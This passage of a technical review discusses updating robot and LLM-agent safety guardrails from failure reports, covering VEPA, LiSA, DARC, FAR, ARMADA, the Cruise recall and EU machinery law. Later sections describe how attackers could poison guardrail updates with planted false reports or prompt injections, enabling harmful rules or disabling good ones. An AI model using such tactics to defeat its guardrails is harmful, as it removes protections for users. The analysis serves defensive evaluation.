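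Tomashevskiy tested this in a simulator where a car merges onto a highway while the surrounding traffic switches between different patterns. The table shows the share of time steps with a safety violation, such as a collision or too small a gap, averaged over ten runs:

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
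| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Gate only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

In the table's two middle rows, the worst 1,000 steps of a run have fewer violations than the average over the 1,000-step periods that follow a switch, which is impossible. At least some of these figures must come from different data or a different calculation than the one Tomashevskiy describes.

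The test also doesn't isolate the effect of predicting slow adaptation. The traffic pattern had a 50% chance of switching at every time step, so it switched about 500 times in each 1,000-step period, too often for the car to adapt to any one pattern. The current pattern also gave almost no information about the one ten steps later. The test didn't include a version with an ordinary gate and a fixed threshold, which might have prevented just as many violations. The paper doesn't fully report how well the car drove, so the safer versions may simply have been more hesitant.

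The idea seems best suited to gradual changes, such as wear or a battery running down. When a joint snaps, the system has nothing to predict. Setting C also requires a record of earlier changes and recoveries, and a robot that has never been damaged has no such record for damage.

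## VEPA: updating the safety rules of language-model agents from reported failures

The robot studies do not establish how many cases an update fixes and how many it breaks. Researchers have measured both for language-model agents, in which a large language model (LLM) carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to read files, send emails or change records. A guardrail checks each proposed action and allows or refuses it. The agent corresponds to the task policy, and the guardrail corresponds to the safety critic and the gate.

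Most guardrails have no equivalent of a recovery policy. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) describes existing guardrails as classifiers that block unsafe content and leave the organisation to start again. Blocking is often enough, because refusing to send an email changes nothing, whereas a drone that does nothing falls. But blocking can do harm, for example if the agent has already withdrawn money from one account and the guardrail blocks the deposit into another.

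A few guardrails do help the agent recover. The one in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can explain a problem, such as a missing user ID, so that the agent can revise its plan. If the retries run out, the guardrail blocks the action and alerts a person. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) is closest to the robot systems because it uses a safety monitor and a learned recovery policy.

Data is also easier to collect with guardrails. When a robot recovers, nobody can observe whether it would have failed otherwise, but a person can read a blocked email and judge whether it would have leaked a secret. So even a guardrail that prevents every leak can yield examples of what to block, as long as somebody reviews its decisions.

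### Rules that a program can check

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, built a guardrail that learns by changing a list of formal rules. An LLM first converts each proposed action into a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. The values come from a fixed list, which includes "unknown". A rule combines one or more conditions with a decision, for example:

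- If the data are confidential and the recipient is external, refuse.

An ordinary program applies the rules, so the same record always gets the same decision. If no rule applies, an LLM can decide instead.

The LLMs' weights never change, and editing one rule leaves the others intact, so VEPA avoids the forgetting that affects neural networks. The list of fields and values is also frozen, so VEPA can learn about a new attack only if these fields can describe it. The LLM that fills in the record can also make mistakes or be misled by an attacker's text, and VEPA would then apply its rules correctly to a false record.

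### From a reported mistake to a new rule

Suppose the rule above stops an agent from sending a contract to the company's outside lawyer, who is authorised to see it, and a user reports the mistake. The next update goes as follows:

1. The system adds the case to an archive of mistakes, which also contains labeled cases that no rule covered. A second archive holds the cases that the current rules decide correctly.
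2. An LLM receives the rules and examples from both archives, and proposes a change. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
3. A verifier, which is an ordinary program, checks that the rules are valid and that no two rules with opposite decisions could ever apply to the same action. It covers every combination of values that the fields allow, including ones that have never occurred.
4. If the check fails, the LLM receives the reason and can avoid the same error in later proposals. Otherwise, the program runs the new rules on both archives and scores them.
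5. After up to 30 proposals, the system selects one version of the rules.

The LLM might first propose a rule that allows any action with an authorised recipient. The verifier would reject this, because sending a confidential file to an authorised outsider would trigger both the old rule and the new one. The LLM could then keep the new rule and rewrite the old one to cover only unauthorised recipients.

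In VEPA, the value "unknown" satisfies a "not" condition unless the rule excludes it. The rewritten rule would therefore still block sending a confidential file to an outsider whose authorization is unknown, which is the safer choice. But a rule that allows sending any data that is not confidential would also allow sending files of unknown sensitivity.

### Balancing repairs against regressions

Each version of the rules gets one score for the archived mistakes it repairs and another for the correct decisions it keeps. Both range from 0 to 1. VEPA selects the version whose lower score is highest:

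| Version | Mistakes repaired | Correct decisions kept | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

VEPA would choose B, which can be a poor choice when mistakes are rare. Suppose the archives contain 20 mistakes and 300 correct decisions, and treat the scores as simple shares. Version A then repairs 14 mistakes and breaks 3 correct decisions, while B repairs 17 and breaks 30. VEPA still chooses B because it compares shares, not numbers of cases. A team could avoid this by requiring a minimum score for correct decisions, such as 0.99.

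VEPA limits the damage by keeping a rule that passes the verifier inactive until enough labeled cases support it. The system counts the cases the rule covers and checks how many have labels that match the rule's decision. A rule needs 13 supporting cases if none contradict it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

These numbers come from a Bayesian estimate of the rule's error rate, which starts with every rate equally likely. A rule becomes active when the median of the estimate falls to 5% or less. After s supporting cases and no contradictions, the median is

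1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1))

This median is 5.2% for 12 cases and 4.8% for 13. But a median of 5% means there is only an even chance that the true error rate is below 5%, and being 95% sure of that would take 58 cases without an error. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time would still get 13 cases in a row right about a quarter of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the looser test so that rules could become active with little feedback. They acknowledge that the count can be too optimistic because it may include cases the LLM used to write the rule.

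### The test stream

The main test combined three collections of recorded agent runs, with 3,293 examples in total. The guardrail should refuse 52% of them. In each of ten rounds, every method decided whether to refuse new actions, then received the correct labels for half of them and updated itself.

Failures are far more common in this test than they should be in a finished product. Nguyen and colleagues don't give the number of mistakes per round, but if the stream used every example, each round had about 330 actions and 165 labels. VEPA starts without rules, so all 165 labeled cases in the first round would go into its archive of mistakes. A guardrail that gets 29% of its decisions wrong would produce about 48 labeled mistakes per round.

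The decisions are scored with macro-F1, which averages one score for refusals and one for permissions. Each score is

2 × correct decisions of that type / (decisions of that type made + decisions of that type that were right to make)

Suppose 50 of 100 actions are unsafe, and a guardrail refuses 45 of them and 9 of the 50 safe ones. Its score for refusals is 2 × 45 / (54 + 50) ≈ 0.87, its score for permissions is 2 × 41 / (46 + 50) ≈ 0.85, and the average is 0.86. A guardrail that allows 9 unsafe actions and refuses 5 safe ones also averages 0.86, although it allows nearly twice as many unsafe actions.

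Regression is the share of previously correct decisions that become wrong after updates. If a guardrail gets 80 decisions right at first and later gets 3 of those wrong, its regression is 3.75%, no matter how many other mistakes the updates fixed. To compare the methods fairly, Nguyen and colleagues used only cases that every method got right at the start.

### What the updates fixed and broke

VEPA was compared with four other methods that update from the same labels. LiSA keeps a memory of policies written in ordinary language, and AGrail keeps a written checklist. RIPPER is an older algorithm that learns if-then rules from all the labeled cases so far, and a Hoeffding Tree is a decision tree that grows as new cases arrive.

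| Method | Macro-F1 after ten rounds | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

In a longer test with 30 rounds, an LLM without memory scored 0.71, which is the clearest figure for an unchanged guardrail. The three methods that updated all scored higher, with the Hoeffding Tree at 0.77, LiSA at 0.81 and VEPA at 0.85. Leaving the guardrail unchanged avoids regressions but also leaves all its mistakes uncorrected.

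If macro-F1 is treated as the share of correct decisions, repairs and regressions can be roughly estimated from these figures. The unchanged guardrail gets 71 of 100 actions right. VEPA's updates break about 3 of these, so they must repair about 18 others to reach 86. LiSA's updates break about 6 and repair about 15. About half of VEPA's lead over LiSA would then come from breaking fewer correct decisions. The estimate is rough partly because the 0.71 comes from the longer test.

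The ten-round comparison also favours VEPA because it scores only the actions that VEPA's active rules covered. In tests on the separate collections, those rules covered 80 to 89% of actions by the end. When an LLM decided the remaining actions, VEPA still scored highest over the whole stream. In the 30-round test, VEPA led LiSA by 0.04, which was less than the spread between runs (0.07 for VEPA and 0.06 for LiSA).

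Most of VEPA's benefit came from the verifier, which checks proposed rules before VEPA uses them. Removing the verifier lowered the score by 0.13, while removing the evidence test lowered it by only 0.03.

Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the share of labeled actions to 5%, or about 16 per round. VEPA scored 0.79, and the best other method scored 0.74. But fewer rules can reach 13 supporting cases with so few labels, so VEPA may have decided far fewer actions by rule. If this test also counted only the actions covered by a rule, the score would not reflect this drop.

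### How LiSA generalises from few reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting with fewer reports. The guardrail handled 50 or 60 requests a day for five to ten days, and at the end of each day it received only the cases it had got wrong. Without updates, the guardrail scored 0.818, which suggests about nine or ten mistakes a day at first.

LiSA leaves the underlying guardrail unchanged and adds written policies to its instructions. Each night, an LLM turns the day's reports into at most three broad policies. One such policy allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information. A broad policy lets one report help with many later cases, but it can be wrong for some of them.

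LiSA therefore looks for groups of similar cases with opposite labels and writes narrower rules for them. In one example, telling others which event a friend attended was acceptable for a public lecture but not for a meeting of a fringe group. The narrower rules give the LLM both sides of the distinction and the number of cases behind each.

Broad policies also have to pass an evidence test. LiSA calculates a cautious estimate of how often a policy is right, which is the value that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability, and compares it with a threshold of 0.55. With no contradictions, the estimate is 0.22 after one supporting case, 0.549 after four, and 0.61 after five. A policy therefore needs five supporting cases, or about seven if there is one contradiction.

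However, LiSA's first count includes reports that may be unrelated to the policy, because every report from the day counts as support if its correct label matches the policy's recommendation. Suppose eight of the day's nine mistakes were wrongful refusals. Each new policy that recommends allowing something then starts with eight supporting cases and one contradiction, which is enough to pass, even if only one report was about its subject. VEPA avoids this by counting only cases that meet the rule's conditions.

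LiSA scored 0.962 on new requests. It scored 0.931 without the narrow rules and 0.959 without the evidence test. The evidence test made little difference to the average when all reports were correct, though results varied more between runs without it.

LiSA scores much lower in VEPA's test because the data and scoring method are different. A careless reimplementation is unlikely to be the cause, since four of LiSA's authors also worked on VEPA.

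### Wrong and planted reports

The evidence test matters more when reports are wrong. Kim and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% or 20% of reports at random:

| Guardrail | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Broad policies only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Stored individual cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
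| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

LiSA without its evidence test scored only 0.854 when 20% of reports were wrong. Wrong labels did the most damage to broad policies, because one bad report can affect many later decisions. Every updated guardrail in the table still did better than the unchanged one.

When 10% of the labels were wrong, VEPA's score fell from about 0.86 to 0.81, LiSA's from 0.80 to 0.76, and AGrail's from 0.78 to 0.77. Nguyen and colleagues call VEPA more robust, and it still had the highest score of the three, but its score also fell the most.

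Errors in real reports are unlikely to be random. A user notices immediately when a guardrail blocks a harmless email but may never find out about a leak, so updates based on user reports would mostly make the guardrail allow more. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, related to each other or systematically wrong.

An attacker can also choose which false reports to send. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by corrupting labels only for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the agent reads, such as a web page. VEPA still improved from 0.68 to 0.83, compared with 0.78 for LiSA and 0.75 for AGrail. But these scores cover all types of action, so a guardrail could get much worse at stopping prompt injections and still improve overall.

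An attacker could exploit VEPA's evidence counts in two ways. Thirteen false reports could activate a harmful rule if no genuine case contradicts it, which is more likely when the rule covers only a narrow situation. A single false contradiction can also disable a good rule. For example, a rule with 20 supporting cases is active, but one contradiction raises the requirement to about 32. The LLM would then decide the cases that rule covered, and it may be easier to fool. The tests don't cover either attack, and the evidence count treats 13 reports from one person the same as one report from each of 13 people.

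One defence is to have people confirm reports before the system learns from them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guardrail that works this way. Staff at the security company Sangfor confirm each new type of threat and collect at least 30 examples. LLMs then generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the guardrail. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help.

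Generating thousands of harmful messages for training is easy and does no damage, but a robotics team would need an accurate simulator to generate collisions as easily and safely.

### DARC: choosing recovery attempts in advance

VEPA and LiSA update the part of the system that permits or blocks actions. DARC, presented in *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), learns what an agent should do after a failed attempt, then freezes this recovery policy. It deals with failures to complete a task, which are not necessarily dangerous.

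Before deployment, DARC runs the agent on development tasks and identifies the most common type of failure. It then rules out recovery methods that don't address this type. It tries the remaining methods on training tasks, records their success and cost, and chooses a short sequence of them. After deployment, the agent tries these methods in order and stops when one succeeds.

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 training tasks with a short hint, which takes 10 steps per attempt, and 70 with a full manual, which takes 30. If it tries the second whenever the first fails, it solves 85 in either order. Starting with the hint takes an average of 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 steps per task, while starting with the manual takes 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 33, so DARC would start with the hint.

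The table shows success rates with one of the three language models tested. The ACE method gives the agent a broad set of recovery advice learned from the training tasks.

| Task | Agent alone | ACE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld, unseen) | 39.6% | 54.5% | 90.3% |
| Tasks across several apps (AppWorld, normal) | 23.2% | 54.8% | 95.8% |
| Tasks across several apps (AppWorld, challenge) | 13.4% | 35.7% | 54.0% |
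| Extracting financial data | 38.0% | 80.5% | 94.5% |

With the other two models, ACE did better than DARC on the harder app tasks, by about 5 and 9 percentage points.

Identifying the type of failure reduced the number of sequences to search but did not clearly improve success. On the household tasks, limiting the search to suitable recovery methods meant comparing 40 sequences instead of 400. The limited search led to 99.3% success, compared with 98.5% for a search through all the methods, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both results come from a different selection procedure than the 90.3% in the table.

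Wang and colleagues also tested whether a frozen policy still works on a related task. A policy chosen for one kind of financial data scored 89.5% on a second kind, while the policy chosen for that second kind scored 90.0%. In the other direction, the transferred policy scored 96.0% and the policy chosen for the task scored 99.0%. But this was an easy test, because the two policies differed only in whether the agent saw one worked example or two.

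When Wang and colleagues tested recovery methods meant for another type of failure, success on the financial tasks fell to 37.8%, about the same as without any recovery. A frozen recovery policy can therefore stop helping if the agent starts to fail in a different way. DARC assumes that each family of tasks has one main type of failure, which doesn't change. Wang and colleagues froze the policy to keep it stable and easy to audit, and did not compare it with one that kept learning.

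DARC also needs a reliable signal that an attempt has failed. On the app tasks, the benchmark's checker provided this signal, so part of the improvement may come from getting another try after each failure. The method assumes that a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. The household simulator can restart from the same state, but an agent that has sent a confidential file to the wrong person cannot undo that before trying something else.

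## Updating in reviewed rounds: retrained robots, a vehicle recall and European rules

Between freezing the safety components for good and updating them at every step, a team can update them in rounds:

1. Every component stays frozen while the robots work, and the team records failures and near-failures.
2. The team retrains a copy on the old data together with the new.
3. It tests the copy on recorded cases and in fresh trials, including cases that the old version handled correctly.
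4. It releases the copy as a new version, and recording starts again.

The robots then never run a version that nobody has tested, but they all keep a known fault until the next release.

Robotics researchers already retrain in rounds, though mostly to improve the task policy. Two recent systems, FAR and ARMADA, show what this can achieve. Neither has a separate learned recovery policy, so they are evidence about retraining in rounds rather than about updating a recovery policy.

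### FAR: retraining after every 20 episodes

Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, trained one policy both to do a task and to recover from its own mistakes. The policy first learns by imitating between 3 and 100 demonstrations. In each round, the robot attempts the task from 20 starting positions, with up to three or five attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the arm returns to its starting pose, but the objects stay where the failure left them, and the next attempt begins from there.

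After the 20 episodes, the critics train on the demonstrations, successes and failures. The policy then trains only on the demonstrations and successes, with more weight on actions that the critics rate above average. The failures improve the critics' estimates, but the policy never copies a failed run. These critics estimate future task reward, so they are not safety critics.

Success rates rose over the rounds, and rose faster with FAR than with ordinary retries. Hao and colleagues tested the policy every five rounds, or 100 episodes. They plot the results as curves and don't give a number for the gain from each round.

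FAR also breaks the first rule of the middle course, because the policy changes during use. After each failed attempt, the system finds the sequences of eight actions over which the critics' estimate fell most, and marks the worst 10% as mistakes. For each mistake, it draws 64 alternatives from the policy, keeps those that are neither too close to the mistake nor too far from it, and picks the eight that the critics rate highest. It then takes ten gradient steps to train the policy to choose these alternatives over the mistakes. The update takes up to three seconds, and the robot tries again with random noise added to its movements.

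The table gives average success rates on five simulated tasks, one of them with two amounts of training data:

| Version | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Retries without learning | 68.3% |
| Retries with added noise | 72.0% |
| Retries with learning from the failure | 72.8% |
| FAR (learning and noise) | 74.9% |
| FAR without the preferred alternatives | 61.3% |
| FAR, correcting during the attempt | 56.2% |

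The fifth row matters most for rare failures. When the update only pushed the policy away from its mistake, without giving it a better action to move towards, the robot did worse than with no learning at all. Its success rate at opening a door fell to 44%, compared with 81% for plain retries. Hao and colleagues also found that too many gradient steps reduced success, probably because the policy overfitted to the one failure.

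In the last row, the system reacted as soon as estimates fell during the attempt, much as a gate does. The robot kept returning to places it had already been and made little progress. Judging an attempt after it ended worked better, but a team can do that only if it can accept the attempt failing.

Hao and colleagues report that in simulation, FAR's average success rate with five attempts was 17.6 percentage points higher than the original policy's with one. Retries without learning account for about 12 of those points. On a real arm that had to close a drawer, put a lid on a pot and pour tea, the gain was 11.7 points, or seven more successes in 60 episodes. Both figures describe retries within an episode, not the rounds of retraining.

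### ARMADA: people recover, and the task policy learns

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) leaves the recovery to people. Several robots work at once, and a detector called FLOAT compares each run with the recorded demonstrations. If a run differs too much from even the closest demonstration, the robot calls for help. It moves back to a point before things went wrong, while a person restores the scene. The person then steers the robot through the difficult part, and the recording is used to train the task policy.

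The main test covered four tasks on real robots: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each task began with 50 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of use, with retraining after the first and second.

| Change from the first round to the third | ARMADA | Sirius, an earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | +25.9% | less than a quarter of ARMADA's gain |
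| Share of human intervention | −23.3 points | −8.8 points |

If the 25.9% means percentage points, each retraining added about 13 points on average. That is a large gain, but the effect of one retraining is hard to confirm on a single task, because with 30 trials the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about 18 points either way. Yu and colleagues report how often the robots succeeded in each round, but not how many cases that had succeeded before failed after each retraining. VEPA's tests do provide that figure.

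ARMADA also updates its gate in rounds. At the start of each round, 30 episodes set FLOAT's threshold, which then stays fixed for the 30 evaluation trials. Resetting the threshold matters because FLOAT compares runs using the task policy's own internal representation of the camera images. Retraining the policy can change that representation and therefore the distances FLOAT measures. A team that retrained the policy but kept the old threshold might believe the gate was unchanged, even though the threshold now applied to different distances.

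In a separate test, Yu and colleagues had three robots fold towels in three different scenes for 20 minutes, then retrained the policy. They repeated this cycle three times and tried each new policy in a fourth scene, where success kept rising. The three robots collected more than twice as many human corrections as one robot did in the same time.

After retraining, the policy still failed in some cases because it misjudged how far a mug was turned or how deep the gripper sat on a cup. Yu and colleagues attribute these errors to limits in what the policy can perceive, and conclude that more corrections could not fully remove them. Collecting more failures for the next round would therefore not fix them, and the team would need a better camera or a different network.

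### Making more of each failure

When failures are rare, a round may produce only two or three. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report*, describe a way to get more training data from each one. They group failures by cause and recreate the situation in which each type occurred. They then vary the objects and the scene and record people steering the robot out of the failure, usually for two or three seconds at a time. The task policy trains on these recordings along with the rest of its data.

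A single failure in real use can be enough to reveal a cause, and people can then produce as many examples of the recovery as the training requires. This works for a shirt that slips out of a gripper, but for a robot that might hit a person, the team would have to recreate the situation with a dummy or in simulation.

The finished system folded clothes successfully in 75% of trials and paper boxes in 95%, compared with 50% and 65% for π0.5, another general-purpose robot model. With about 20 trials per task, the gaps are five or six successes. The two models also differ in design and training, so the comparison gives little indication of how much the targeted recordings contributed.

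### The Cruise recall: a rule changed after one accident

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had to revise a recovery behaviour after a single accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Engineers had designed the cars to clear the lane after certain collisions. The cars did not learn this manoeuvre from experience, and people changed the software after the accident. In its November 2023 recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Cruise located the fault in the collision-detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over after some crashes when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

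Cruise also commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The analysis found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of staying still. In the terms used for robots, the recovery action ran as designed, but the gate triggered it in the wrong situation. A stricter gate would not have helped, because the recovery action itself caused the dragging.

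Cruise had detailed recordings of the accident and reported that with the new software the car would have stayed still. It also estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The accident count could hardly have established how often such crashes happen, because Cruise's driverless cars had covered roughly five million miles, and one crash in that distance is compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 0.9 million miles to one in nearly 200 million.

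The case for the revision depended on knowing the cause. Investigators could trace the steps from the wrong classification to the pull-over, and engineers could change that part of the software. Training a neural network on one more collision provides no such link between the accident and the change.

The new version still needed a regression test, even though the cause was known. Cars are designed to pull over because stopping in a traffic lane or on a railway crossing is dangerous. Replaying the October accident can show that the new version handles that case, but a regression test is needed to check that it still clears the lane when it should.

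The delay before the recall also exposed the public to the fault. Cruise kept running driverless cars for more than three weeks after the accident, until California suspended its permits on 24 October and the company paused the whole driverless fleet two days later. Outside reviewers can only act on failures they learn about, and Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the day after the accident but did not clearly tell regulators.

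### What the European rules require

In the European Union, part of this review will become a legal duty before machinery goes on sale. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) replaces an older directive and treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component if a company sells it separately. It excludes the risks of driving on public roads, so it would not have covered Cruise's accident. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. The farm-machinery association CEMA notes in *The new machinery regulation is published* that a correction replaced the original date of 14 January.

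Some products need an independent body's assessment, not just the manufacturer's own declaration. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Regulation's list also covers machines with such a system built in, so a manufacturer can't avoid the assessment by developing its own recovery policy instead of buying one.

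Whether the stricter rules apply depends largely on what "self-evolving" means. A critic that updates at every step, like the one in Recovery RL, clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a frozen critic does. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that most components built with machine learning probably fall under the stricter rules even if they stop learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. This interpretation is not official, and Intertek sells testing services.

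The Regulation's introductory text offers some support for a narrower reading. It describes machines that can learn new actions. Under it, manufacturers should also consider risks from an intended evolution of behaviour during the product's life. Both phrases fit a system that keeps changing after sale better than one whose weights stay fixed. Freezing a recovery policy could let a manufacturer avoid the compulsory outside assessment if the narrower reading is right, but would make no difference at that stage if Intertek is right.

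Annex III of the Regulation limits what learning may change. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

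These conditions allow learning, but the manufacturer has to show in advance that no update can lead to a hazard. That is hard to show for a neural network that trains on whatever happens next. It is easier for an update with a known direction, such as the version of Tonkens and colleagues' method that can only make a gate stricter. Even then, the manufacturer has to show that the stricter gate is safe, and it would not be if it made a drone stop in mid-air.

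The same annex requires two kinds of record. The machine must log interventions and the versions of safety software installed after sale, and keep the log for five years after each installation. Self-evolving systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. Both records exist so that a manufacturer can prove to an authority that the machine complies. A team that wants to test each new version against old failures has to keep its own archive, because a failure that happens once every three years would be gone from a one-year record before it happened again.

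Updating in rounds fits this structure fairly well, provided the manufacturer plans for it. Under the European Union's introductory text, the first risk assessment should cover software updates the manufacturer already foresees. A later change counts as substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and significant new protective measures are then necessary. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment before the modified product goes into use. A planned monthly retraining within fixed limits could therefore fall under the original assessment, while an emergency redesign after an accident might not. The wording does not settle how closely a manufacturer can foresee the result of training on failures that have not happened yet.

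An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed how these rules relate to the EU's AI Act. It came into force on 27 July, as ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* confirms. It moves machinery from one list in the AI Act to another, so some of the Act's duties no longer apply to machinery. The purpose is to regulate AI in machines through the machinery rules, according to the recital quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Commission will have to adopt further legislation to fill in the details, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

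According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the level of protection is supposed to stay equivalent, and manufacturers may use technical standards written for the AI Act until specific standards for machinery exist. A manufacturer designing a learning safety component now therefore knows the general duties but not yet all the detailed requirements.

### The cost of waiting for a release

Whether a round of testing is worth the delay depends on how common the known fault is, how likely an update is to cause a regression, and how quickly anyone would notice it. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots that each complete 500 episodes a day, and a known fault causes one failure per million episodes. If the next release is 30 days away, the fault will cause about 15 more failures before then.

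The manufacturer could release an untested fix today instead. Suppose the fix works, but has a 10% chance of causing a regression that makes one episode in 10,000 fail. Such a regression would cause 50 failures a day. If it took three days to notice and undo, that would be 150 failures, or 15 on average once the 10% chance is included. The two choices then come out equal:

| Situation | Expected failures if the team waits 30 days | Expected failures if it releases at once |
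|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 | 15 |
| Known fault ten times as common | 150 | 15 |
| Regression noticed after 30 days instead of three | 15 | 150 |

The last row shows the more likely danger for a recovery policy, because its failures are rare and may go unreported. The table also assumes that testing catches every regression and that all failures are equally bad. If the known fault can kill someone and the regression would only break a vase, waiting looks much worse.

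A gradual release reduces both risks. If the manufacturer installs the update on ten robots, those robots will complete 35,000 episodes in a week. A regression that affects one episode in 10,000 has a 97% chance of showing up that week, and would cause three or four failures on average instead of 150. The other 990 robots keep the known fault for the week, which causes another three or four failures.

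The team can also run a new safety critic on every robot while only the old one affects the robot's behavior, and then study the cases in which the two disagree. This works less well for a new recovery policy, because nobody can observe the result of an action the robot didn't take.

Until the release is ready, a team can restrict what the robots do. It can lower the gate's threshold, keep the robots away from where the failure happened, disable a manoeuvre or stop the fleet, as Cruise eventually did. The first three also change the system and need at least a quick test, since a robot that is no longer allowed to pull over will stop somewhere else. Stopping the fleet removes the exposure completely if the machines are safe when standing still, but the manufacturer loses work during the delay.
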